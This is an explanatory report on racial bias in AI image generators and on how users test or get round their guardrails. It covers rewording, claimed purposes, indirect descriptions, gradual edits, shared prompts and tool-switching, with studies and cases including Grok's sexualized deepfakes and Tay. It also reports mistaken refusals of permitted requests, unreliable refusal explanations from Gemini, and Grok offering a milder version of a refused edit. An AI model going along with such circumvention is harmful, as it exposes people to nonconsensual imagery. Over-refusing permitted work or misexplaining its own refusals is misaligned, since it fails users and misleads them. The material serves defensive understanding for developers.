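Banning race words also wouldn't stop users from choosing people by race. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea from American antidiscrimination law that other facts can stand in for race. They prompted three generators with places, occupations and surnames, 50 of each, and compared the people in the pictures with demographic statistics. The results varied notably with both the kind of proxy and the model. A user who couldn't write "white" could try a surname or a town instead, which a developer could hardly ban.

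### How much a prompt reveals about its purpose

Judging by context is difficult because a short prompt contains very little of it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 users who ask for pictures of white people wants propaganda, and that those users are five times as likely as the rest to write "only white people". About one in 200 of the people who write those words would then want propaganda, so a developer who refused them all would turn away about 200 harmless requests for each harmful one.

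The calculation would give a different result if propagandists made up a large share of the people asking, or if the wording were much stronger evidence that the person asking was a propagandist. Neither seems likely for a request for a crowd in a park.

However, a developer can judge a request by its content without guessing at the user's motives. A slogan, a uniform or an instruction to make another group look like vermin is evidence in the prompt or the finished picture. OpenAI's rule on hateful symbols works this way because, according to *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a complete ban could have erased meaningful conversations.

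When a request contains no such evidence, it makes sense to draw the picture. Judging by context then leads to the same result as following the description, and the word "only" isn't enough to change that.

### Equal treatment and unequal histories

The case against treating every group alike is that groups have different histories, so the same words can mean different things for different groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) criticizes machine learning research for treating any differentiation between groups as unfair. One of its examples is Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis. In another, Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch, a white British actor, to play the last emperor of China.

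The paper proposes two measures for language models. Difference awareness is a model's ability to treat groups differently, and contextual awareness is its ability to do so only when it should. A developer needs both, because a model that always distinguished between groups could score well on difference awareness while stereotyping everyone.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) accepts that identical treatment protects people against arbitrary discrimination, but warns that applying it rigidly can cause serious factual errors. The jury in the table is an example. An image of an all-white jury in Mississippi in 1955 shows how courts excluded Black citizens, whereas an all-Black jury there would be fiction. A developer may reasonably let the tool draw both, but a history teacher would want it to distinguish between them.

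Identical rules can also protect people unequally. *Unveiled by a Prompt* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a test in which a Guardian reporter asked chatbots to edit pictures of people in religious dress. ChatGPT removed an AI-generated woman's hijab, a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, but declined to remove a woman's dress. It treated all three religions the same, but this left people without protection if their religion asks them to cover their hair.

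A developer can apply the same standard to every group and still answer some paired prompts differently. A ban on the slogans of racial supremacist movements, whatever race they favor, would block the "white pride" poster and allow the "Black pride" one. It would give no reason to refuse a picture of a white family. Unequal histories explain why some slogans are hateful, but they don't make ordinary pictures of white people hateful.

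This leaves the developer to decide which histories justify an exception, and outsiders may not trust that decision. Strict equality is easier to check, because anyone can swap one word in a prompt and compare the answers. A reasonable compromise is to treat groups alike unless the developer has published a reason for the exception.

### What OpenAI and Google say their tools should do

OpenAI's published rules come closest to following the description, though some prohibitions depend on context. The October version of the *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, outside developers' instructions, and users' requests. Guidelines come last, and even a hint from the context can override them. A model should honor a user's request unless it conflicts with something higher up.

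Under this ranking, a request for "a white veterinarian" overrides any guideline about showing a range of people, but not a higher rule against hate. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including bans on hateful content directed at protected groups and on contributing to violent extremist agendas, and a rule to "uphold fairness".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behavior. But OpenAI acknowledges in the October version of the Spec that its products don't yet fully reflect it, so the Spec is better evidence of what the company wants than of what a user will get.

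Google's published aims for Gemini also prioritize following the user's directions, but they don't explain how this applies to race. Raghavan's 2024 post is still more specific on this point.

### What the tools draw when race is open

OpenAI's most detailed figures on representation are from March 2025, several models ago. OpenAI compared DALL·E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation, on prompts that described individuals or groups without giving their race. The table shows the percentage of people in each category.

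| Category | DALL·E 3, individuals | 4o, individuals | DALL·E 3, groups | 4o, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer model drew a wider range of people overall, mainly because it drew more Black people. But the share of East Asian people fell by more than two thirds, and Southeast Asian people were still almost entirely absent.

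OpenAI also counted how many prompts produced more than one race across 20 pictures. For individuals, the share rose from 52% to 85%. The measure is lenient because one picture of a person of a different race is enough. If each picture had a 95% chance of showing a white person, a set of 20 would still include at least one person of another race about 64% of the time.

A separate test used prompts whose wording implies who should appear, such as "the founding fathers". The people in the images matched expectations 92% of the time for DALL·E 3 and 97% for 4o. Mismatches of this kind had embarrassed Google, and OpenAI had made them fairly rare by its own measure. But the test left out prompts that state a race outright, and OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model followed those.

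The increase from 67% white for 4o to 96% for GPT Image 1.5 in 2026 may not be a real step backward, since the two tests used different prompts and different classifiers can sort the same faces differently. Google's models also tend to overrepresent white people. Of the three generators that Mucher and colleagues tested, Google's Imagen 4 Fast did so the most and drew lighter, more uniform skin tones.

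### Do they follow a stated race?

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often ChatGPT Images or Nano Banana, Google's current family of image models, draws people of the race a user specifies. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 reports results for hateful images but has no figures on this.

*ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites someone who reported in September 2025 that Adobe's Firefly generator mixed races in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. Popular AI cautions that such reports aren't controlled audits, and people whose pictures came out right have little reason to post.

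The most relevant experiment, from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers two models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. The benchmark has 1,831 sets of three prompts about the same scene. One set asks for a person sprinting on a track, then a Black person, then a white person. The first prompt shows the model's default, and the other two show whether it follows a request that agrees with a stereotype as readily as one that contradicts it.

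Across all the sets, which also cover gender, age and religion, among other things, Qwen-Image followed 72% of the requests that agreed with the stereotype and 48% of those that contradicted it. In scenes where all three default pictures had shown the stereotype, it followed 97% and 54%. Nearly a third of the pictures for contradicting requests in those scenes still showed the stereotype.

These rates overstate the problem for everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenes where they had found a stereotyped default. Some of the failures may also be pictures in which the AI judge couldn't classify the person. The gap between the two kinds of request is harder to dismiss, and it complicates paired tests. A generator might draw a Black sprinter but fail to draw a white one because of its training data, even if it has no rule about race.

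Dai and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 only with prompts that did not specify the attribute. GPT Image 2 returned a picture almost every time. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and profession. A test of whether it follows a stated race would therefore have to count missing pictures as well as wrong ones.

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older open models, none from OpenAI or Google. The models failed to draw an East Asian husband with a white wife, but could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. Stating a race could also change the gender balance, even when the user hadn't mentioned gender. For the prompt "tennis player", 51% of the players one model drew were women. Adding "South Asian" cut this to 22%.

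Researchers have at least tested commercial tools on stated nationality. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* used DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to draw people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28% showed traditional dress, sometimes in activities where it would be impractical. Prompt rewriting may explain part of this. One of the two models had added the word "traditional" to the prompts for half of the pictures that showed such dress, compared with 17% of the rest. A user who names a nationality may therefore get a person of that nationality in traditional dress without having asked for it.

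## What do users try when an image request is refused?

Image generators often don't explain clearly why they refused a request. For *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) read 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about six AI tools for making text and images. Many users complained of stock replies that didn't say which words had caused the refusal or which rule they had broken. Without that information, users formed what the researchers call folk theories about how the checks worked, and some tested their theories by changing a request and sending it again.

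An invented rule makes it easier to compare the kinds of attempt that recur. Suppose a developer forbids its image generator from drawing hats. A chat model rewrites each request, an input check reads the text and any uploaded photographs, and an output check looks for hats in the finished image. The developer keeps a log. One user wants a portrait of his late grandfather, who always wore a flat cap outdoors.

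| Kind of attempt | What a user might do | What it mainly tests | What the log could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap and compare | Ask for a man in a hat, then a woman in a hat | Whether the checks treat similar requests alike | Two prompts that differ by a word |
| Demand all or none | Ask for a crowd in which everyone wears a hat, or nobody does | Defaults, and filters that react to single words | "Only" or "no" added to an earlier prompt |
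| Leave the request unfinished | Ask for a man holding a sign, without the sign's wording | Hidden prompt rewriting | A prompt that breaks off |
| Reword | Write "headgear" for "hat" | The input check | Near-copies of a blocked prompt |
| Give a reason | Say the picture is for a museum of hat-making | The chat model and any check that weighs context | The same request with a purpose attached |
| Describe without naming | Ask for a tweed dome with a small peak | The input check, then the output check | A harmless-looking prompt blocked at the output stage |
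| Edit in small steps | Add a headband, make it taller, add a peak | Whether the checks consider earlier steps | A chain of edits to one picture |
| Repeat | Send the same prompt ten times | Randomness anywhere in the system | Identical prompts |
| Change tools | Go to a generator without the hat rule | Another developer's guardrails | A refusal, then nothing |

The grandson and someone selling banned hat pictures could leave identical entries in the log. Users often learn less from an attempt than they think.

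### Comparing two answers

By comparing similar requests, users can find out that a generator treats them differently, but not why. Gao and colleagues quote one user who asked Microsoft's Copilot for an image of Batman and Catwoman getting married, which the filter blocked. The same request with Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes, went through. Another user found that DALL·E rejected Elon Musk's name but accepted those of other famous people, and suspected the developers of "letting their personal bias get in the way". In 2024, users made the same kind of comparison between Gemini's answers about white and Black families.

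The suspicion could be right, but one pair of requests can't establish it. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent 400 prompts about American politicians to three image generators every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked 17% of the requests. If a system blocked requests at random at that rate, two equivalent prompts would get different answers about 28% of the time.

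Larger comparisons are more convincing. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 blocked political prompts about countries such as China and Russia at much higher rates than equivalent prompts about Western countries. That pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI had written a rule about those countries or a classifier had learned to associate them with forbidden content.

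Refusals can also vary by subject. When Dai and colleagues tested Google's Nano Banana 2, it returned no picture for 44% of prompts about race, 30% of those about religion and 19% of those about professions. A user who swaps one race for another may therefore get two refusals and conclude that the tool treats both races alike, when it may have refused both prompts because they mention race.

### Asking for everyone or no one

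A user who notices a default can ask for its opposite. If the hat generator always draws bareheaded crowds, the user can ask for a crowd where everyone wears a hat to see whether the bare heads were only a default.

A filter that searches for words would block "a man with no hat" because it contains the word "hat", even though the request complies with a rule against hats. Something similar seems to have happened to a DALL·E user in Gao and colleagues' sample, who reported that the generator wouldn't accept "headshot" in a request for a portrait. The user thought the cause was the word's second, violent meaning.

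When a tool refuses a request for "only" one group or for "no" members of another, the cause may be a rule about selecting people by race or a filter reacting to the wording. A user can narrow down the cause by asking for the same people without "only" or "no". If the tool accepts the request but draws the wrong people, the cause may be a limit of the image model rather than a guardrail.

### Exposing the hidden words

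Suppose the developer adds "bareheaded" to every description of a person to keep hats out of the images. If a user then enters the unfinished prompt "a man holding a sign that says", the sign might read "BAREHEADED". Users exposed DALL·E 2's additions this way in 2022. The trick reveals some of the added words, but not the instruction behind them. Developers can easily spot unfinished prompts in a log, although some people submit them by accident.

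Users don't need this trick when a system returns the rewritten prompt along with the picture. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* got rewritten prompts this way from both DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen.

Greene and colleagues used the same feature to study a prohibition. All of their prompts named a politician, but only 1% of OpenAI's rewritten versions did. The rewriting also added details, so a prompt about Tim Walz, then running for vice president, became a request for "a Caucasian male politician". In an app that hides the rewritten prompt, the user would have seen only a picture of a stranger and might have concluded that the model couldn't produce a likeness of Walz.

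### Rewording the request

Users who reword a refused request are mostly testing the checks that read text, hoping to learn which word caused the refusal. One ChatGPT user complained on Reddit that finding the words could mean rewriting a message ten times, which used up much of the user's message allowance. None of the image tools that users believed were blocking particular words published a list of them.

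*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, used logistic regression to estimate which words in prompts were associated with rejection by DALL·E 3. Sexual words such as "erotic" were, but so were "body" and "fingers". The researchers caution that this wasn't a comprehensive audit, but it suggests why the artists found the moderation hard to predict, since words like "body" are hard to avoid when describing a picture of a person.

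To measure the effect of rewording, Greene and colleagues had GPT-4o turn 200 news headlines into image prompts and then rephrase each prompt without changing its meaning. When OpenAI blocked at least one of the two versions, it blocked both only about 25% of the time. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, blocked both 96% of the time.

Rewording seems to have worked very well against OpenAI's system, but this may be partly because the system gave different answers to the same prompt from one week to the next. Of the prompts that OpenAI blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the weeks. A user whose second wording succeeds may therefore credit the new words when the old ones would have worked too. Sending the original again alongside the new version would test this, but frustrated users probably don't often do so.

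Rewording can still work on later systems. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* found that plain-language attempts needing no technical skill succeeded in up to 74.47% of cases.

Many people reword refused requests that the policy allows. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, included a request for a map of a mental hospital from which the player has to escape. GPT Image 2 refused to draw it. A game designer who reworded the request would leave the same record as someone trying to get round a prohibition.

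### Giving a reason

A user's stated purpose can legitimately affect whether a request should be allowed, as it does under OpenAI's rule on hateful symbols. Users of all six tools in Gao and colleagues' study complained that the checks ignored this context and blocked harmless fiction, horror and historical material. One ChatGPT user pointed out that a story set in medieval times will probably contain fighting.

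Anyone can claim a purpose, and the developer usually can't verify it. If the hat generator makes an exception for museums, a user may get the picture by falsely claiming to work for one. If the rule has no exceptions, the claim should change nothing, and a user who gets the picture anyway has learned that the chat model can be persuaded to break the rule.

The user's reason may also reach only some of the safety layers. A chat model could accept the museum story and pass the request on, but an output check that receives only the picture would then block the image of the hat. To the user, the system would seem to have reversed its decision.

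A real curator wouldn't have thought to mention the museum in the first request, so a reason given only after a refusal can look suspicious in the log even when it is true. Developers can judge the reason better by checking whether the request fits the stated purpose. A curator would probably care about the period and the style of brim. Adding "for a museum" to an otherwise unchanged prompt gives the developer no extra reason to believe it.

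### Describing a thing without naming it

The grandson could avoid the word "hat" and ask for a tweed dome with a small peak. A simple word filter would let this through. An input check based on meaning should catch it, and an output check should detect a flat cap regardless of the prompt's wording. If he gets the picture, he learns that both checks failed.

The Guardian came across a real case in October 2026, during its test of religious dress, in which ChatGPT removed a hijab, a turban and a nun's habit. The reporters also tried Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Google's Gemini. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), Grok removed the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman when asked. Gemini refused, on the grounds that it couldn't alter real people's appearance without their consent. But when the Guardian asked it to make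 the woman look more "western", Gemini drew her without the hijab. The same thing happened with the Sikh man's turban.

Gemini's explanation doesn't make sense. The woman was AI-generated, so there was nobody to ask for consent. Gemini had also said that it couldn't remove head coverings from photos of real people, yet it removed the nun's habit without raising that objection. Users in Gao and colleagues' study had noticed that chatbots' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. One wrote, "ChatGPT doesn't actually know why the content policy kicked in." A user who plans the next request around such an explanation may be relying on a rule that doesn't exist.

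The second request may not have got round a prohibition. Google declined to comment, and Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate told the Guardian that removing a Muslim woman's hijab might not distinctly violate platform rules, though she considered it harmful. The test does show that Gemini's refusal depended on the wording. The model may also have removed the hijab because it associated "western" with uncovered hair. If so, someone who typed the word without thinking of the hijab would have received the same picture.

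An output check that examines only the finished picture would miss this edit, because a bareheaded woman looks ordinary. The check would have to compare the result with the original to detect that a head covering had been removed.

A missing hijab in a generated image doesn't prove that anyone asked for its removal. In *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a letter to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image and headshot tools. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair, although the user hadn't requested it. Developers therefore need to check the prompt as well as the image to tell whether a user was trying to get round the guardrails or the tool malfunctioned.

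### Editing in small steps

The grandson could build up the cap in steps by uploading a photograph and asking for a headband, then a taller headband, then a peak at the front. Each request changes little, and none mentions a hat. This tests whether the checks cover the whole conversation or only the latest instruction.

An output check should still detect the cap when it finally appears. A rule against removing hats would be harder to enforce, because each finished picture would look acceptable on its own. If the system compared each version only with the one before, it might detect only that the hat had become slightly smaller. It would need to compare the latest version with the photograph the user first uploaded.

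Even a system that checks the prompt and the uploaded image together, as OpenAI's does, needs a record of earlier edits to catch a gradual change. With that record, a developer can see a series of requests that all change the image in the same direction, although ordinary photo editing produces such series too.

Sometimes the chatbot itself suggests a milder edit. In the Guardian's test, both ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove the dress from an AI-generated woman. When the Guardian asked Grok why it had treated the hijab differently from the dress, Grok offered to do a "less explicit version" of the edit. A user who gets such an offer learns roughly where the limit is without having to search for it.

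### Sending the same request again

Users can repeat a prompt to see whether it is refused again. The result may change because the chat model can rewrite the same prompt differently each time and the image model can draw a different picture. One ChatGPT user asked for pencil sketches of foxes, and the system blocked one of the four. The request hadn't changed between sketches, so the block most likely came from something in that picture or from an error by the output check.

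Greene and colleagues sent the same prompts to three image generators every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI's system generally blocked between 15% and 20% of them, but not the same ones each week. Across the three generators, only three prompts were blocked in all 18 weeks.

However, someone who repeats a request over several weeks can't tell whether a different result comes from chance or from a change to the system. Stability AI blocked almost none of the prompts until late October 2024, then suddenly blocked about 64% two weeks before the presidential election, though the researchers had seen no clear change in its policy. A test run only in mid-October would have missed this increase.

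Even when testers repeat a test after a short interval, they can't always tell why the results changed. Reuters tested whether Grok would make sexualized pictures of people, and ran a second batch of 43 prompts five days after first asking xAI for comment. Grok complied with 29 of them, a lower rate than in the first batch. Reuters couldn't determine whether the model or the policy had changed or the difference was random, and xAI didn't say.

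Some mistaken refusals are consistent. Dai and colleagues found neutral prompts that Nano Banana 2 refused on all three tries, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. A user who repeated that prompt would learn that the model keeps refusing it, but not whether the policy forbids the picture.

Repetition is the easiest tactic to detect, since a developer only has to count identical prompts from one account. Some users suspect that developers do keep count. One DALL·E user complained to other Redditors about a hidden "ban" counter, and another stopped using the tool for fear of triggering more warnings. Counting refusals without checking whether they were correct could therefore drive away people who had done nothing wrong.

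### Passing on what worked

Users can learn these methods from each other. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a December 2025 WIRED report about a Reddit thread where people traded advice on getting Gemini to change the clothing in photographs of women. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, which another user supplied. In its own limited tests, WIRED found that simple requests in plain English could still turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini deepfakes.

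The companies' answers show why it can be hard to say which rule such a picture breaks. Google pointed to its ban on sexually explicit content, but a bikini picture isn't necessarily explicit. OpenAI said it had loosened some guardrails that year for adult bodies in nonsexual situations, but still forbade users to alter another person's likeness without consent. Under OpenAI's rule, the bikini edit is forbidden unless the woman has agreed to it, however mild the picture looks, and her consent can't be determined by checking the output.

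Users who copy a shared prompt that already works don't leave a series of failed attempts behind, but the developer may see the same unusual wording arrive from many accounts within a few days. Reviewing accounts one at a time would miss this. The advice is often on a public forum, though, where the developer's staff can read it too. Reddit removed the request and the fake after WIRED reported them, and said it had banned the forum. OpenAI told WIRED that it bans accounts that generate explicit deepfakes.

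On X, which has Grok built in, users can make their requests in public. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes a complaint by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl.com. She alleges that several accounts replied to a photograph of her in January 2026 by asking Grok for sexualized versions, and that Grok posted them, including one without her hijab. If these unproven allegations are accurate, xAI and anyone reading the thread could see which requests had worked.

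xAI has since gone after at least one user in court. The News International's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over alleged sexualized ‘deepfakes’* (2026) reports that the company sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly breaking its terms of service by making and sharing such images.

### Moving to a less guarded tool

The grandson could also switch to a generator that draws hats. He would learn that the refusal came from the first developer's rule or checks, not from a limit common to all image models. That developer would learn almost nothing, because its log would show a refusal and no further requests, just as if he had given up.

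Switching tools was an effective strategy in 2024. Greene and colleagues sent the same prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and the smaller service StarryAI. OpenAI and Stability AI both blocked a prompt in only about 10% of the cases where at least one of them did. StarryAI blocked none of its 7,200 requests. OpenAI also rewrote prompts to remove politicians' names, so a user who wanted a recognizable politician had a reason to switch even when OpenAI accepted the request.

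Well-known chatbots could differ just as widely. Reuters sent ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama the same or nearly the same prompts it had sent Grok, and all three refused to produce any pictures. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon have sued Musk's companies, alleging that Grok's inadequate safeguards let users make sexualized images of people without their consent.

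Models that anyone can download or run on a public website can have even fewer guardrails. *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), by the nonprofit AI Forensics, investigated Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing such models. Hugging Face hosts small apps called Spaces, many of which let visitors edit pictures in a browser. The investigators took the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked each, in one plain sentence, to undress an AI-generated person. Seven complied without any rewording of the request. Only 3% of the Spaces the investigators audited showed any evidence of checking the finished pictures.

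The investigators tested each model with one request, which shows what it will produce but not how often. They also monitored what visitors asked for, partly by setting up their own Spaces. Of the requests they saw, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. These requests came from people using particular editing tools, some perhaps after a refusal elsewhere, so they are weak evidence of what users of image generators ask for in general.

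They do show that the host of an open model can see attempts that the original developer no longer can. Hugging Face's policies forbid intimate images made without consent. In August, AI Forensics followed up with a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, which would let the platform find these Spaces before visitors do.

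## Why can developers expect their guardrails to be tested?

Anyone who can write a sentence can test an image generator's guardrails, and can usually tell from the picture whether the attempt worked. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) attribute the rush of attacks on chatbots in late 2022 to the same low barrier to entry. They report that people exposed faults in each major company's new language model within hours of its release, and many of those people had no use for the forbidden output.

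### Different motives, similar requests

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who had openly attacked language models, including software engineers, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error after wondering whether a model would do a particular thing. Another said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" A third couldn't get a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and Marvel's Drax, so they asked for a story about the characters' inner feelings instead and liked it better.

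People were testing the limits of computer systems out of curiosity long before AI image generators existed. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris wrote a program that disrupted much of the early internet "simply to see if it could be done", and many people have broken the copy protection on games as a hobby.

Other participants had more serious aims. Many worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in the open, and one hoped to be hired to do it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that some academic researchers wanted to fill technical gaps or make models safer, while others wanted to study the ordinary users they had noticed attacking chatbots.

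The 28 interviews can't show how common each motive is. Inie and colleagues recruited the people most active in public discussions, and all the interviewees described their intentions as harmless, so the sample leaves out anyone making abusive material in private. The interviews also covered only text models.

A PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts in which X users prompted Grok. According to The Guardian, nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

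People with different motives can send similar requests. One professional red-teamer told Inie and colleagues that their team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and copied what "literally every Twitter user" had been doing. Another participant explained to someone a weakness in a website that illustrated children's stories with Stable Diffusion. That person tried it out, and the site produced pictures of people with their heads cut off. The site's log would have looked the same if that person had wanted to frighten children.

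### What a refusal adds

When a generator refuses a harmless request, the user has an obvious reason to try again. A refusal also gives people who were only curious a goal. Inie and colleagues' participants most often pictured the model as a fortress, and talked about "getting around the walls" or bypassing a guard. One said the hard part was knowing what to want, but that with "an actual goal" they were "full of ideas".

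Suppose a generator draws a man with a toy sword but refuses to draw him with a real one. The user now knows that the boundary lies somewhere between the two. They might next ask for a fencing foil or a sword in a museum case to find out where it is, even if they had no interest in swords before the refusal.

Some participants had made a game of trying to get a chatbot to do a particular thing, such as suggest cannibalism, and one challenged friends and family to play. The game would be pointless if the chatbot did so readily.

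A refusal may also make the picture more attractive. According to the psychologist Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, people who believe they are free to do something feel an urge to regain that freedom when someone restricts it. This could explain why a user who cared little about a picture wants it once the generator refuses to make it. The theory predicts a weaker reaction from someone who never expected to get the picture, so reactance should be strongest when a developer blocks something that users could make the week before.

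Developers can expect users to try again, whether out of reactance or curiosity. The two motives are hard to tell apart because both lead to a second attempt, and the interviews don't distinguish them.

### Attention for a surprising result

Many of the 28 participants mentioned social credit or engagement on social media as a motive. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and thought that about 100,000 people had seen the result. That request broke no rule, so surprise alone can attract an audience. A picture that also embarrasses a large company should attract at least as many people.

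People also want such pictures for political arguments. A request about race can produce a useful screenshot whatever the generator does, because a refusal will offend some people and a picture may offend others. Someone who wants to make a point about a company's politics therefore has little to lose by trying.

Warnings attract attention too. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok's edits of photographs of real women got more than 27 million views, according to *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. Anyone who read a warning like that learned about the danger, but also that the method worked. Someone had complained to one of Inie and colleagues' participants that publicizing ways round a chatbot's rules was turning them into "a new passion".

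Attention also makes faults look more common than they are, because users post the strange pictures and not the ordinary ones.

### Three billion images a week

Even a very rare fault will appear often in a popular product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people made more than 3 billion images a week in September, across ChatGPT and the models that outside developers use. A fault that affected one image in a million would therefore appear about 3,000 times a week, or once every three or four minutes. OpenAI reported 4 billion images a week in November, which would raise that to about 4,000 times.

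The developer would have trouble finding that fault first. If each test image independently has probability p of showing it, the chance of seeing it at least once in N images is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance, N must be roughly 3/p.

| Share of images with the fault | Appearances per week | Test images needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
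| 1 in a million | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 30 | 300 million |

OpenAI's users make 3 million images in about ten minutes. A team that checked 10,000 images before launch would have about a 1% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a million images.

If only one image in 10,000 came from someone deliberately testing the guardrails, that would still be 300,000 tests a week, nearly a hundred times the 3,112 hostile prompts OpenAI used in its own test of Images 2.0.

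Mistaken refusals could prompt even more testing. OpenAI's 2025 system wrongly refused up to 0.7% of requests in a set meant to reflect everyday use. At that rate, 3 billion requests a week would produce up to about 21 million mistaken refusals. This is only a rough indication because the rate comes from an older system, but it suggests that mistaken refusals may give far more people a reason to test the guardrails than malice does.

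The calculation treats faults as random, and many aren't. A guardrail might hold for almost every prompt but fail nearly every time a user includes one odd phrase. Random testing would probably miss the phrase, but once a user found and posted it, other people could copy it and the fault would stop being rare. OpenAI made copying easier with Images 2.5 by letting users attach the prompt when they share a picture. The company's example is a harmless prompt that was going viral at the time and shows people how they would have looked in the 1980s. A prompt that gets past a guardrail could spread the same way.

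### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft learned how quickly this can happen from Tay, a text chatbot that talked with the public on Twitter in the persona of a good-natured young American woman. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours the account was parroting users and then producing racially and politically charged posts of its own.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse Tay's commenting skills. The next day, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized for the posts and said they didn't represent what the company stood for or how it had designed Tay.

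Coordination may explain why the bot failed so fast, but it's a weak excuse. A bot that repeats strangers' words in public lets them reach an audience under someone else's name, and plenty of Twitter users would enjoy that. Microsoft could have expected some of them to try, even if it couldn't have guessed what they would type. Still, it had fewer public examples to learn from than any developer since.

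### Grok: the warnings

xAI had nearly a decade of such examples, and warnings about its own product. In August 2025, it released Grok Imagine, an app for making images and videos with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. A reporter for The Verge got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used it, without asking for nudity.

Ten days after the release, 15 nonprofit groups asked American attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), noted that the app didn't yet offer the Spicy setting for uploaded photographs. The groups warned that xAI could drop this limit at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

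People inside the companies had also seen the problem. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. A person who worked with Grok's image generator said that requests to "undress" someone had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. That figure is one unnamed person's impression, though they were in a position to see the requests.

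X also had a technical reason to worry. It usually found child sexual abuse material by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. A newly generated picture isn't in the database, so the comparison wouldn't automatically flag it. X could foresee this gap without predicting how users would word their prompts.

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had only two or three members, according to two of the Post's sources. Three senior leaders responsible for safety and model behavior announced their departures in early December. A CNN report carried by the California television station KEYT cites one source who said that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok.

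### Grok: the surge and the response

In December, xAI built its editing tools into X, where Grok answered requests in public, so other users could see which requests worked. The Guardian reported that users coached one another on prompts.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In their New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, a 14-fold increase from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection manually, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

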